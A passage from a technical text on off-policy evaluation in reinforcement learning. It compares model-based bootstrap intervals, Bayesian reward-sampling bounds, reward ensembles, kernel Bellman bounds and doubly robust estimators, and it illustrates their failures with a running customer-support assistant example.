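Alternatively, the designers can test every candidate on the whole log and divide $\delta$ among them, as they would for repeated checks. The list of candidates must still be independent of the log. Suppose B really does succeed 80% of the time, so that the new policy is worth 0.78 and the old one 0.61. With 10,000 requests in the expected proportions, the empirical Bernstein bounds for the new policy are:

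| Procedure | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| One policy, fixed in advance | 0.67 |
| 10 candidates, $\delta$ divided among them | 0.63 |
| 100 candidates, $\delta$ divided among them | 0.60 |
| Candidate chosen on 2,000 requests, tested on 8,000 | 0.65 |

With 100 candidates, dividing $\delta$ loosens the bound just enough to prevent a justified switch. Splitting the log gives 0.65 regardless of how many candidates the designers consider, but they may choose the wrong candidate using the smaller part.

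A learned reward model can safely choose the candidate in either procedure if it was trained without the test records. Its errors may lead to a poor candidate, but they can't make the lower bound invalid. The test must use real outcomes. If the test records contained the reward model's scores instead, B would score 0.8 in both parts of the log, and the split would remove only the random part of the selection bias.

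Thomas and colleagues also run the procedure repeatedly, deploying each policy that passes and using it to collect more data. The guarantee then applies to each round separately. In the version they recommend, later rounds reuse earlier test data, even though those data influenced which policies the system deployed and so which candidates it considered next. They accept this small dependence because reusing the data lets the test set keep growing, and they expect the exact bound to be conservative enough to outweigh the added error.

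## Intervals built from the model's own uncertainty

The interval around a direct estimate can account for more than simulation noise. Designers can refit the model to slightly different data, or swap in other models that fit about as well, and see how much the estimate changes. The case for this approach is strong because a model can often extract far more information from a log than importance weights can.

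### Where a model beats reweighting

In the five-step support task, importance weights reduced 10,000 logged conversations to about a hundredth of an effective run. Suppose the log records whether each of the five answers solved the customer's problem. A model with only two parameters, the success rates of A and B, can then use all 50,000 answers. About 2,500 of them are B's, enough to estimate B's success rate with a standard error of 0.01. The estimate for the new policy is about 0.42 per request, with an ordinary 95% lower bound of about 0.41.

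This precision comes from assuming that B works equally well whatever the customer has already received. Suppose B's success rate drops from 40% to 10% for customers who have already had two long explanations. The new policy would then solve 27% of requests. But the log would contain only about a dozen B's sent to such customers, so the model's lower bound would still be about 40%.

Models also work in some cases where importance sampling can't. *Bootstrapping with Models* gives the example of medical records from doctors whose treatment policy is unknown, so the action probabilities that importance sampling divides by are missing. It also recommends models when the target policy always takes the same action in a given situation, because a trajectory's weight is then zero if the logging policy took a different action at any step.

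### Resampling the log and refitting the model

The bootstrap, which earlier gave approximate bounds from weighted returns, also works with a model's estimate. *Bootstrapping with Models* fits a model of the environment to each resampled log, runs the target policy in that model many times and averages the returns. After 2,000 resamples, it sorts the averages from lowest to highest and takes the one 5% of the way up as the lower bound.

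The spread of the 2,000 estimates serves as an estimate of the spread that 2,000 fresh logs would have produced. The paper calls the resulting bounds "semi-safe" because a small log may not represent that variation well.

Its first test was a mountain-car problem. The logging policy acted at random, and the target policy reached the goal in about 35 steps. The model was a table with an entry for each combination of position, speed and action. If the log had no data for a combination, the model left the car where it was. Each step had a reward of −1, so missing data lowered the estimate. The experiment ran the procedure on 400 logs of each size. The model-based bound approached the true value with fewer trajectories than the bootstrap of weighted returns, except on small logs, where one form of weighting gave a tighter bound. Bootstrapping weighted returns already needs only about a tenth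 as much data as the exact bounds, so the comparison was demanding. The model-based bound also exceeded the true value much less often than the permitted 5% of the time.

In the second test, CliffWorld, a moving point had to steer around cliffs to a goal. Its true motion followed a linear formula with random noise. One model used linear regression, so it could learn the motion exactly. The other used the squares and cubes of position and speed but not the values themselves, so no amount of data could make it right. Its lower bound quickly settled at a level that happened to be too low, which was safe but looser than necessary. A different wrong model could have produced a bound that was too high, and resampling would not have revealed the error, because all 2,000 refitted models would have had the same fault.

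*Bootstrapping with Models* separates two causes of bias. One is missing data, which forces the designers to guess how the environment responds. They can guess pessimistically, as in the mountain-car test. The other is a model class that doesn't contain the real environment, and this bias remains however large the log becomes. The paper also proves a limit on the total:

$$|\hat V - V| \le 2\sqrt{2}\,L\,r_{\max}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\!\left[W \log\frac{p(\tau)}{\hat p(\tau)}\right]},$$

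where $L$ is the number of steps, $r_{\max}$ the largest reward per step, and $p$ and $\hat p$ the target policy's trajectory probabilities in the real environment and in the model. The expectation is the KL divergence between the two. Even a divergence of 0.01 allows a bias of 28% of the largest possible return, so subtracting this limit from the lower bound would usually leave nothing useful.

The importance weight $W$ appears because the model learned from the old policy's trajectories, while the bias depends on the new policy's. For the same reason, the paper suggests testing the model on held-out trajectories and weighting its errors by $W$. This check is sensible, but it brings back the high variance that the model was supposed to avoid.

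### Proofs for tables and for bandits

A model class can't be wrong if it contains every possible environment. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers problems with a limited number of situations and actions. A table of transition frequencies can represent any such environment, provided that what happens next depends only on the current step, situation and action. A table that ignored how many long explanations a customer had received would fail in the same way as the two-parameter model above.

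The method generates new logs from the fitted table under the logging policy instead of resampling the recorded trajectories. It applies the same estimator to each new log and sets the interval's width from the differences between these estimates and the original. It can also use incomplete trajectories, because fitting the table requires only single steps.

Wang and colleagues prove that the interval's coverage approaches the intended level as the log grows, provided the logging policy sometimes takes each action the target policy would take, in the same situation and at the same step. The proof gives no guarantee for a log of fixed size. In a two-state test with 100 trajectories from a different policy, the 95% intervals covered the true value 93% of the time and had an average width of 1.36. Intervals from resampled trajectories covered the true value 92% of the time, with an average width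 of 1.53.

A harder test used a grid with a cliff along one edge. Each move cost 1 point, a fall cost 50, and random slips often sent the agent in the wrong direction. Over 100 repetitions, the 95% intervals performed as follows:

| Logged trajectories | Coverage, regenerated logs | Average width | Coverage, resampled trajectories | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72% | 687 | 93% | 944 |
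| 100 | 86% | 96 | 99% | 67 |
| 200 | 88% | 5.6 | 94% | 5.6 |
| 500 | 95% | 3.5 | 93% | 3.5 |

With 50 trajectories, the regenerated logs gave intervals that were hundreds of points wide on average but missed the true value 28% of the time. A few enormous intervals probably account for most of that average. Wang and colleagues present shorter intervals as their method's advantage, but with 200 trajectories both methods gave the same width at this level, and theirs had lower coverage. The coverage gap was six percentage points, which is too small to be conclusive with 100 repetitions. An event that never occurs in the log has probability zero in the fitted table, so it can't occur in any regenerated log.

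Another method with a proof applies to target policies that keep learning while they run. *Thompson sampling*, for example, is an algorithm that gradually shifts towards actions that have given good results. Praharaj, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference*, estimate the average reward such an algorithm would earn over a fixed number of steps. Their method, Bandit Simulation for Inference, fits a reward distribution for each action, then runs the algorithm thousands of times in the fitted simulator. It also calculates how much the average would change if each fitted parameter were slightly different. For a logging policy that doesn't learn, the interval is

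$$\hat V \pm \frac{z}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\nabla f^\top\,\hat\Sigma\,\nabla f},$$

where $f$ gives the algorithm's value for any setting of the simulator's parameters, $\nabla f$ is its sensitivity to each of them, $\hat\Sigma/n$ is the estimated covariance of the fitted parameters, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

The support assistant's new policy doesn't learn, so its value is $0.1\,p_A + 0.9\,p_B$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the success rates of A and B. The value's sensitivities to these rates are therefore 0.1 and 0.9. With 10,000 real one-step outcomes, B's success rate has a standard error of 0.022, and the interval for the policy's value is 0.42 ± 0.04. The corresponding one-sided lower bound is about 0.39, which is higher than the betting bound (0.36) and the empirical Bernstein bound (0.34), but its 5% error rate is only approximate.

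The proof requires that each action's rewards be independent draws from a fixed distribution of known type, such as success or failure, and that the fitted parameters be roughly normally distributed in large logs. The logging policy must also keep trying every action. If the logging policy was itself learning, the method needs specially weighted estimates and intervals about 1.4 times as wide for three parameters at the 95% level. When the type of distribution is unknown but extreme rewards are rare, Praharaj and colleagues simulate normally distributed rewards instead. Their proof then widens the interval by up to twice the most reward per step that the algorithm could lose by not always choosing the best action. They omit this term from their experiments, arguing that it becomes small over a long run.

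In the experiments, coverage was reliable even when the real rewards followed a skewed distribution and the simulator used a normal one. Another test simulated 250 calls under three payment schemes, using data from a randomised trial of payments for answering phone surveys in Uganda. The method's intervals had accurate coverage for Thompson sampling, while all the comparison methods fell well short. Those methods were designed for policies that don't learn, so this was a hard test for them. The simulation also gave each payment scheme a fixed success rate, which automatically satisfied the method's assumptions. Real calls might violate them, for example if response rates changed during the study.

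### Sampling reward functions

The intervals so far come from logs of real rewards. Another approach tries to get a bound when the designers have only demonstrations or preferences. Many reward functions fit such data, so the designers keep a large sample of them and give more weight to those that fit better.

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a *prior*, a probability distribution over reward functions before seeing any data. They assume the demonstrator picks better actions more often, and a number $c$ measures how reliably. They then sample reward functions from the *posterior*, which is the prior updated by the demonstrations. For each sampled reward function, they compute how much worse the target policy does than the best policy under that function. The 95th percentile of these losses is the *value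 at risk*, and they take a slightly higher percentile to allow for the limited number of samples.

They tested the method on 200 small grid worlds in which each type of terrain had an unknown cost. With a single demonstration, the average bound on the loss was 0.94. The bound held in 98% of worlds across the log sizes they tried. An earlier theoretical bound gave 142.6 from the same amount of data and would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94.

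The "95% confidence" that Brown and Niekum attach to the bound covers only the error from drawing a limited number of reward functions, which a longer computation would reduce. The percentile itself describes the posterior, so it has the stated error rate on average over worlds drawn from the prior, if demonstrators also behave as assumed. A certificate requires that error rate in each particular world, where a posterior percentile may not have it. The test matched the method's assumptions closely, since the researchers drew the true rewards at random and used optimal demonstrations. When 20% of the demonstrator's actions were random and the researchers set $c$ to 50, which treats the demonstrator as highly reliable, the bounds were often too low. With $c$ between 1 and 10, the bounds were highly accurate.

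The prior can even determine the bound by itself. Suppose the support designers think there is a 10% chance that answer B succeeds 40% of the time and a 90% chance that it succeeds 80% of the time. The raters' comparisons would look the same in both cases, so the posterior probabilities stay at 10% and 90%. The 5th percentile of the new policy's value is then 0.42, which is correct. If the designers had started with 2% instead of 10% for the lower success rate, the 5th percentile would be 0.78, however many comparisons they collected.

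Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, made the approach fast enough for Atari video games. They first trained a neural network to summarise each game screen as 64 numbers, the features $\phi(s)$. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, $r(s) = w^\top\phi(s)$, and the Bradley–Terry formula measures how well each set of weights $w$ explains the rankings of demonstrations. The target policy's value is then

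$$V_w = w^\top \Phi, \qquad \Phi = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\Big[\sum_t \phi(s_t)\Big].$$

The designers run the target policy in the game to estimate its total features $\Phi$, then multiply $\Phi$ by each sampled $w$. This gives thousands of possible values for the policy from one set of runs, and the 5th percentile is the lower bound. Sampling 100,000 reward functions took about five minutes on a laptop, whereas the older method needed more than ten hours for one.

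In the test, the 12 demonstrations were ranked by true game score, so the rankings contained no rater error. Policies A to D had progressively more training on the true score. Another policy did nothing, which prolonged the game for thousands of steps and let small predicted rewards add up.

| Game and policy | Mean predicted value | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 480.6 |
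| Beam Rider, D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 |
| Beam Rider, do nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout, A | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Breakout, D | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 |
| Breakout, do nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout, trained on learned reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401.0 |

In Beam Rider, the 5th percentile showed that the do-nothing policy was poor, even though it had the highest mean predicted value. The 5th percentile worked less well in Breakout, where the do-nothing policy scored no points but had a bound of 1.0, twice policy A's. The policy with the highest true score, 401, had by far the lowest bound. Brown and colleagues suggest that this was because the best demonstration scored only 32, so the rankings contained no evidence about play that scores as high as 401.

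They then added one game from each of these two Breakout policies to the ranking, in the correct order, and ran the sampling again. The high-scoring policy's bound rose to 289.1 and the do-nothing policy's fell to −13.5, which corrected an error that had remained after 200,000 samples from the original posterior.

Rankings don't determine the scale of the reward, so Brown and colleagues fix the length of $w$ at 1. They can compare policies on that scale, but the bounds aren't in game points, so the bound of 31.5 for policy D can't show whether D will score at least 1,000 points.

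### Reward ensembles

A simpler way to measure uncertainty is to train several reward models and see how much they disagree. The members of such an *ensemble* usually differ in their random starting weights, the order of their training data or the part of the data they use. Designers can get a cautious estimate by taking the lowest prediction or by subtracting a multiple of the spread from the average.

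Suppose five members all score A at 0.6, and score B at 0.76, 0.78, 0.80, 0.82 and 0.84. Their estimates of the new policy's value run from

$$0.10 \times 0.6 + 0.90 \times 0.76 = 0.744 \qquad\text{to}\qquad 0.10 \times 0.6 + 0.90 \times 0.84 = 0.816.$$

The true value is 0.42. B's true success rate of 0.40 is more than twelve standard deviations below the ensemble's average, so no ordinary safety margin would be wide enough to include it.

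The interval fails because the members share most of their error. Member $k$'s error on B is $e_k = b + u_k$, where $b$ is common to all members and $u_k$ is specific to that member. The disagreement among members depends only on the $u_k$. Adding members averages out the $u_k$ and brings the ensemble closer to 0.80, but leaves $b = 0.40$ unchanged. We would expect a shared error here because all five members learned from the same raters, who preferred B.

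Ensembles help when their members make different errors, as they did in McKinney and colleagues' gridworld. To get different errors in the support example, the designers would need to train a member on different evidence, such as whether customers wrote back about the same problem. Adding members that differ only in their random starting weights would not be enough.

Resampling the comparisons has the same weakness, because each resampled set contains the same raters' preference for B.

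### Bounds from a class of value functions

*Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* builds its intervals without fitting a simulator or using importance weights. It works with the *Q-function*, written $Q(s,a)$, which gives the expected return if the system takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then follows the target policy. The true Q-function satisfies the *Bellman equation*, by which the value now equals the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

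$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma\,Q(s',a')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next situation and $a'$ the target policy's action there. Each logged step gives a noisy check of this equation. The method combines the errors from all pairs of logged steps, giving more weight to pairs with similar situations and actions. The result, called the *kernel Bellman loss*, should be small for the true Q-function.

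The designers choose a class of candidate Q-functions and keep those whose loss is small enough to be explained by chance. The lower bound is the lowest policy value among the remaining candidates, minus a small allowance for simulation noise. The upper bound is the highest value plus the same kind of allowance. If the true Q-function is in the class, it passes the test with high probability, and then the lowest value among the remaining candidates can't be above the true value. This argument doesn't require the logging policy's action probabilities.

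In tests on balancing a pendulum and moving a puck up a hill, the intervals contained the true value. They were narrower when the function class used fewer features, because fewer candidates could remain. According to the paper, a smaller class is also more likely to leave out the true function.

In the support example, suppose the designers allow only functions that give A and B the same success rate. About 95% of the log is A, so the surviving functions cluster around 0.6 as the log grows, and the new policy's true value of 0.42 falls outside the interval. The interval would keep narrowing with each new batch of data until a much larger log ruled out every function in the class and revealed the mistake.

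### Valid intervals, and uses for the others

The intervals with proofs are valid, exactly or approximately, if the log contains real outcomes, the model class contains the truth, and the log covers what the new policy will do. Most also need a large log. Preferences can't replace the outcomes, because the two-worlds argument applies to every procedure that uses only a reward model's inputs, including posterior samples and ensembles built from comparisons alone.

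Intervals that fail these conditions can still help rank policies. An error that affects two policies equally cancels when the designers compare them. If two versions of the support assistant both use B for 90% of requests and differ only in how they write A, the reward model overrates both by 0.36 but may still rank the better one higher. The error doesn't cancel in a comparison with the old policy, which seldom uses B.

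Brown and Niekum used a single demonstration of safe driving to rank three policies by a bound on their loss. The bound was 0.85 for a policy that avoided collisions, 1.09 for one that ignored other cars and 2.44 for one that tried to hit them. A worst-case bound from the same demonstration ranked the collision-avoiding policy last, because it kept to the right-hand lane while the demonstrator changed lanes at random. Brown and colleagues had similar success with four styles of human play in Beam Rider. The bounds were 5.8 for good play, 4.5 for poor play, 2.4 for a player who only pretended to shoot at enemies and 0.8 for one who sought out enemy fire, and the true scores fell in the same order.

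A wide interval is also an easy way to find where the data are sparse. In Breakout, the very low bound on the high-scoring policy justified collecting a ranking of its play, and one game was enough to change the result. Disagreement among ensemble members can similarly help choose cases for human raters or small trials, although it would not have identified B.

Designers can also use the intervals to reject candidates before running real trials. They might drop any policy whose interval lies entirely below the old policy's estimated value, or whose lower end is far below that of its rivals. Mistaken approval is more dangerous than mistaken rejection, which loses an improvement, as it would have in Breakout, but doesn't put a bad policy into use. The support assistant's ensemble estimates the new policy's value at 0.744 or higher and the old one's at about 0.61, so the new policy would easily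 pass this screen, and only a test on real outcomes would stop it.

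## Correcting the reward model with logged outcomes

The reward model predicts that B solves 80% of requests. In a log of 10,000 requests, about 500 got B, which solved only about 200 of them. A *doubly robust estimator* uses the logged outcomes to correct the direct estimate. It measures the reward model's errors on the logged requests, reweights them to match the new policy's choices, and adjusts the direct estimate by the result.

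### The one-step estimator

Designers who have real outcomes can use the log to estimate the reward model's average error under the new policy, which is the bias of the direct estimate. Write $\hat r(x,\text{new})$ for the model's prediction on request $x$, averaged over the answers the new policy would give. Adding and subtracting the prediction gives

$$V = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(x,\text{new})\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\big[R - \hat r(x,a)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(x,\text{new})\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[W\,(R - \hat r(x,a))\big].$$

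The second step is ordinary importance sampling, applied to the residual $R - \hat r$ instead of the outcome $R$. Replacing the expectations with averages over the log gives the estimator:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\hat r(x_i,\text{new}) + W_i\big(R_i - \hat r(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

Correcting a reward model with logged outcomes is similar to methods statisticians have used for incomplete data since the 1970s. In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) analyze how the correction behaves when its inputs are wrong.

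For the support assistant, every record starts from the direct estimate of 0.78. A solved B then adds $18 \times 0.2 = 3.6$, and a failed B subtracts $18 \times 0.8 = 14.4$. Records of A change little, and their corrections average zero because the model is right about A. The expected total is

$$0.78 + 0.05 \times 18 \times (0.4 - 0.8) = 0.42,$$

which is the new policy's true value.

The correction also removes the effect of the arbitrary zero point in preference scores. If the model scored A at 5.6 and B at 5.8, the direct estimate would be 5.78, the corrections would average −5.36, and the sum would still be 0.42. But the larger residuals would make the estimate much noisier, with a standard error of 0.21 at 10,000 requests instead of 0.025. Designers should therefore put the scores on the same scale as the outcomes before applying the correction.

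The reward model must not be trained on the records used to correct it. A model fitted only to raters' comparisons meets this condition if the log was not used in its training. When designers fit the model to the log itself, they can split the log in two, fit a model on each half, correct it with the other half and average the two estimates. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, recommend this because it uses every record in the correction and keeps the estimate unbiased.

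### Two ways to be unbiased

The derivation above used the correct importance weights and assumed nothing about the reward model. The estimator is therefore unbiased however bad the model is, provided the logging probabilities are known and there is full overlap. It is also unbiased if the reward model is exactly right and the weights are wrong, because the residuals then average to zero for every request and answer. The estimator is called "doubly robust" because either condition is enough to make it unbiased.

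Often neither condition holds exactly. Many systems don't record their action probabilities, so the designers have to estimate them. Write $\hat\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the estimate and, as before, $e$ for the reward error. Dudík and colleagues show that the bias is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V_{\text{DR}}] - V = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\left[\left(1 - \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid x)}{\hat\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid x)}\right) e(x,a)\right].$$

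Each answer contributes the *product* of its probability error and its reward error. Two errors of 10% would leave a bias of about 1%.

Suppose the designers estimate that the old policy gave B to 6% of requests, when the true rate was 5%. This is an easy mistake to make: about one sample of 1,000 requests in twelve would contain 60 or more B's. The weight for B falls from 18 to 15, and the bias is

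$$0.9 \times \left(1 - \frac{0.05}{0.06}\right) \times 0.4 = 0.06.$$

The reward model overrates B, and the smaller weight makes the correction too weak, so part of the overestimate remains. The same mistake lowers the importance-sampling estimate:

| Estimated rate of B | Importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 (correct) | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

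The two methods err by about the same amount here, in opposite directions, because the reward model's error on B happens to equal B's success rate. If the model had predicted 0.44 for B, the doubly robust bias in the last row would have been 0.006. Mistakes in the logging probabilities do much less harm when the method is correcting a good model. Overestimating those probabilities is the cautious choice for importance sampling with non-negative returns, but the designers can't assume it is cautious for the doubly robust method.

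### Reward error times weight

With correct probabilities, the reward model affects only the variance. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single outcome, given the request and the answer. The mean squared correction then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[W^2(R-\hat r)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[W^2\sigma^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[W^2e^2\big].$$

The squared weights multiply both the randomness of the outcomes and the squared reward error. A reward error of 0.4 on B adds 2.59 to this sum. The same error on A would add 0.002, even though A appears nineteen times as often in the log.

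In the support example, the variance per record is this sum minus the square of the average correction. Importance sampling is the special case in which the model predicts zero for everything:

| Predictions for A and B | Outcome noise | Reward error | Squared average | Variance per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 (importance sampling) | 3.89 | 2.60 | 0.18 | 6.31 |
| 0.6 and 0.8 (the learned model) | 3.89 | 2.59 | 0.13 | 6.35 |
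| 0.6 and 0.4 (perfect) | 3.89 | 0 | 0 | 3.89 |

The learned model does not reduce the variance, because its prediction of 0.8 for B is as far from the truth as a prediction of zero. Any prediction for B between zero and 0.8 would have reduced it.

Even the perfect model leaves a variance sixteen times the 0.24 from running the new policy itself. The model predicts B's success rate correctly, but each request still either succeeds or fails, and the estimator multiplies that randomness by 18. Dudík and colleagues note that this part of the variance disappears only when the request and answer determine the outcome.

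Much simpler methods do as well here as the perfect model. A constant guess of 0.4 for both answers gives the same variance to two decimal places. Without any model, the self-normalised weights from earlier reach the same standard error of 0.020 at 10,000 requests. A detailed model helps more when success rates differ widely between requests.

The gain is larger if the reward model is right and B succeeds 80% of the time. The variance per record then falls from 12.4 with importance sampling to 2.6 with the doubly robust correction. If the sample proportions match the true ones, the empirical Bernstein bound would need about 4,800 requests with importance sampling, but only about 2,100 with the correction, to show that the new policy beats the old one's 0.61.

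Dudík and colleagues compared the methods on nine public classification datasets. They treated each predicted class as an action, chose actions uniformly at random for the log, and hid whether any other action would have been correct. Over 500 repetitions, importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator had almost no bias, while a linear reward model used alone had a large bias. The doubly robust estimator also had a smaller total error than importance sampling. The logging probabilities were known exactly, so the experiment shows the reduction in variance but doesn't test the product bias.

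### Many steps

Jiang and Li extended the estimator to many-step problems by treating each step as a one-step problem. They work backwards from the end of a trajectory. At each step, the "outcome" is the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for everything after it, and the model's prediction of that outcome is its estimated Q-function, $\hat Q$. With $Z_{T+1} = 0$ after the last step,

$$Z_t = \hat V(s_t) + \rho_t\big(r_t + \gamma Z_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big),$$

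where $\rho_t$ is the ratio of the two policies' action probabilities at step $t$ and $\hat V(s)$ is the average of $\hat Q$ over the new policy's actions. The estimate of $V$ is the average of $Z_1$ over the log.

Take two support requests in a row and count how many the assistant solves. The new policy's true value is 0.84. For a trajectory with two failed B's, the second step gives $Z_2 = 0.78 - 14.4 = -13.62$. The first step then gives

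$$Z_1 = 1.56 + 18 \times (0 - 13.62 - 1.58) \approx -272.$$

Only about one in 1,100 trajectories under the old policy is like this, and the estimate still averages 0.84 over many logs. But one or two of these records can dominate the estimate from any single log.

Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, write the same estimator without the recursion:

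$$Z_1 = \hat V(s_1) + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,W_t\big[r_t + \gamma\hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

where $W_t$ is the product of the ratios up to step $t$. The bracket is the model's error in the Bellman equation on one logged step. A perfect model makes every bracket zero if rewards and transitions are deterministic. Otherwise the brackets contain random noise, which the weights amplify. Thomas and Brunskill give this as the reason a doubly robust estimator can be less accurate than the model it is meant to improve.

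The amplification is so severe in the five-step support task that, even with a perfect model, 10,000 trajectories would give a standard error of about 5.4 on a total that can only lie between 0 and 5.

Some of this noise is unavoidable. Jiang and Li prove that when the reward comes only at the end and the designers assume nothing about which parts of the history matter, no unbiased estimator can have lower variance than the doubly robust estimator with a perfect Q-function. Designers can get lower variance by assuming more, as with the two-parameter model in the previous section, but Jiang and Li object that every assumption made during evaluation makes the result less credible.

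They also offer a compromise for designers who trust their simulator more than their reward model. This version subtracts the predicted immediate reward plus the predicted value of the state that actually followed, instead of $\hat Q(s_t,a_t)$. This mostly cancels the chance variation in what happens next. It also introduces a bias that grows with the error in the simulator's transition probabilities, although a bad reward model alone causes no bias.

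Their experiments mostly favour the correction:

- In a mountain-car problem with up to 100 steps and 5,000 logged trajectories, the doubly robust estimator beat ordinary and self-normalised importance sampling for all four target policies. Even a constant guess in place of the model usually beat them. The car's motion is deterministic, which removes the noise that the correction can't reduce.
- In a sailing task with random transitions, self-normalised weights did as well for two of the four target policies. For the policy closest to the logging policy, the doubly robust estimator had the smallest error of all the methods, including the model alone.
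- In a 22-step simulation of emails to potential donors, the version that trusts the simulator had the smallest error for every target policy. Jiang and Li had arranged for the model's transitions to be almost perfect and its rewards to be poor, so this was the case the method was designed for.

They then used the estimator to decide whether to replace a random mountain-car policy. For each of 40 candidates, they computed a lower bound by subtracting a multiple of the standard error from the estimate, then chose the candidate with the highest bound if it beat the current policy. The doubly robust version accepted better policies than importance sampling did. With 5,000 trajectories, it was about as safe as importance sampling when they deliberately trained the candidates to perform badly. The bounds rely on a normal approximation and don't account for choosing among 40 candidates, so the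 result supports the method as a practical rule but not as a certificate.

### Lower bounds from corrected estimates

A doubly robust estimate can still provide a certificate. If the designers know the logging probabilities, have full overlap and trained the reward model on separate data, the terms in the one-step estimator are independent and each have expected value $V$. Hoeffding's inequality and the empirical Bernstein inequality then give valid lower bounds on $V$ at any log size, even with a very inaccurate reward model. For the support assistant at 10,000 requests, the empirical Bernstein bound is 0.34 with the learned model and 0.35 with a perfect one, both below the true value of 0.42.

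However, this guarantee fails more easily than the one for importance sampling. If the old policy never used B, the log has no residuals for B, so nothing corrects the prediction of 0.8, and the doubly robust estimate stays near 0.78. Every record is an A with a weight of 0.1, so the terms vary little, and the empirical Bernstein "lower bound" from 10,000 requests is also about 0.78. The importance-sampling bound from the same log stays just under 0.06. In general, when the old policy never takes some actions, the doubly robust estimate is biased by the reward model's error on those actions multiplied by how often the new policy takes them.

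Capping large weights causes a similar failure. In importance sampling with non-negative returns, a cap can only lower the average. In a doubly robust estimate, it weakens the correction. If the designers cap the weights at 5, the expected importance-sampling estimate falls to 0.16, but the doubly robust estimate rises to

$$0.78 + 0.05 \times 5 \times (0.4 - 0.8) = 0.68.$$

With 10,000 requests, the empirical Bernstein bound would be about 0.66. That is above the old policy's 0.59, so the designers would approve the worse policy.

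Cutting off the terms themselves, as Thomas and colleagues do with weighted returns, is still safe for the largest terms. But the inequality also requires a lower limit, and the most negative term here is −13.62. Raising every term below −3 to −3 would increase the average from 0.42 to 0.74. In the betting bound, a very negative term could make the gambler lose more than the whole stake, so the permitted stakes now depend on the largest possible weight, which the bound previously didn't need.

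If designers predict the worst possible outcome, here zero, for any action whose weight they cap or whose outcomes are missing, any remaining error again lowers the estimate, which is the safe direction. But they lose the model's help on the actions for which the log has the least information.

The range of the terms also matters, because a wider range loosens any range-based bound. Dudík and colleagues show that if the weights never exceed $M$ and rewards and predictions lie between 0 and 1, each term lies within $1 + M$ of zero. For the support assistant, the terms span a range of 18, the same as for importance sampling, because the reward model gives every B the same score. If it scored some B's near 0 and others near 1, the terms could range from −17.1 to 18.1. In Mandyam and colleagues' experiments, doubly robust intervals were very wide.

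With estimated logging probabilities, more data no longer removes all the error. Dudík and colleagues prove a bound for any log size that includes a fixed allowance for bias. The allowance is the largest relative error in the probabilities times the average absolute reward error under the new policy. In the example with 6% in place of 5%, the allowance is $0.167 \times 0.36 = 0.06$, which equals the actual bias. But the designers don't know the reward error under the new policy. If they assume only that it can't exceed 1, the allowance becomes 0.17. They would still need a reliable limit on the error in the probabilities, which the reward model can't supply.

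### Using the model where weights are large

Many applications need the most accurate estimate possible, even if it is somewhat biased. Thomas and Brunskill self-normalise the weights at each step, which reduces the variance but adds some bias. This version had the smallest error of the importance-sampling and doubly robust methods in their tests, often by a factor of ten or more, but it didn't always beat the model alone. In one small problem they built, the model could never be right, so its error levelled off while the corrected estimate kept improving. In another, the model quickly became accurate and the correction only added noise.

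Their method MAGIC aims to match the more accurate of the two estimates automatically. It computes a series of estimates, each of which applies the correction up to a different step and uses the model for the rest, then averages them with weights chosen to minimise the estimated squared bias plus variance. In a problem where the early steps were not fully observable but the model described the later ones well, MAGIC was more accurate than both the model and the fully corrected estimate.

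MAGIC chooses the weights using an estimate of the model's bias. It computes a confidence interval around the fully corrected estimate and treats each partly corrected estimate's distance from that interval as its bias. On a short log the interval is wide, so the model appears unbiased. In the support assistant example, if a log happens to contain no B's, the fully corrected estimate is also close to 0.78, and MAGIC would not detect the model's bias. Thomas and Brunskill prove that MAGIC converges to the true value as the log grows, given overlap and bounded weights. This guarantee is *asymptotic*, so it does not limit the error for a log of a given size.

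SWITCH makes the same trade for one-step problems in a simpler way. Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2017), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, use real outcomes for actions with weights up to a threshold $\tau$ and the reward model's predictions for the rest. The bias is the average reward error on the high-weight actions,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\big[e(x,a)\,\mathbf{1}(W>\tau)\big],$$

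where the indicator $\mathbf{1}(W>\tau)$ is 1 for actions above the threshold and 0 otherwise. For the support assistant, any threshold between 0.11 and 18 hands B over to the model, and the estimate returns to 0.78.

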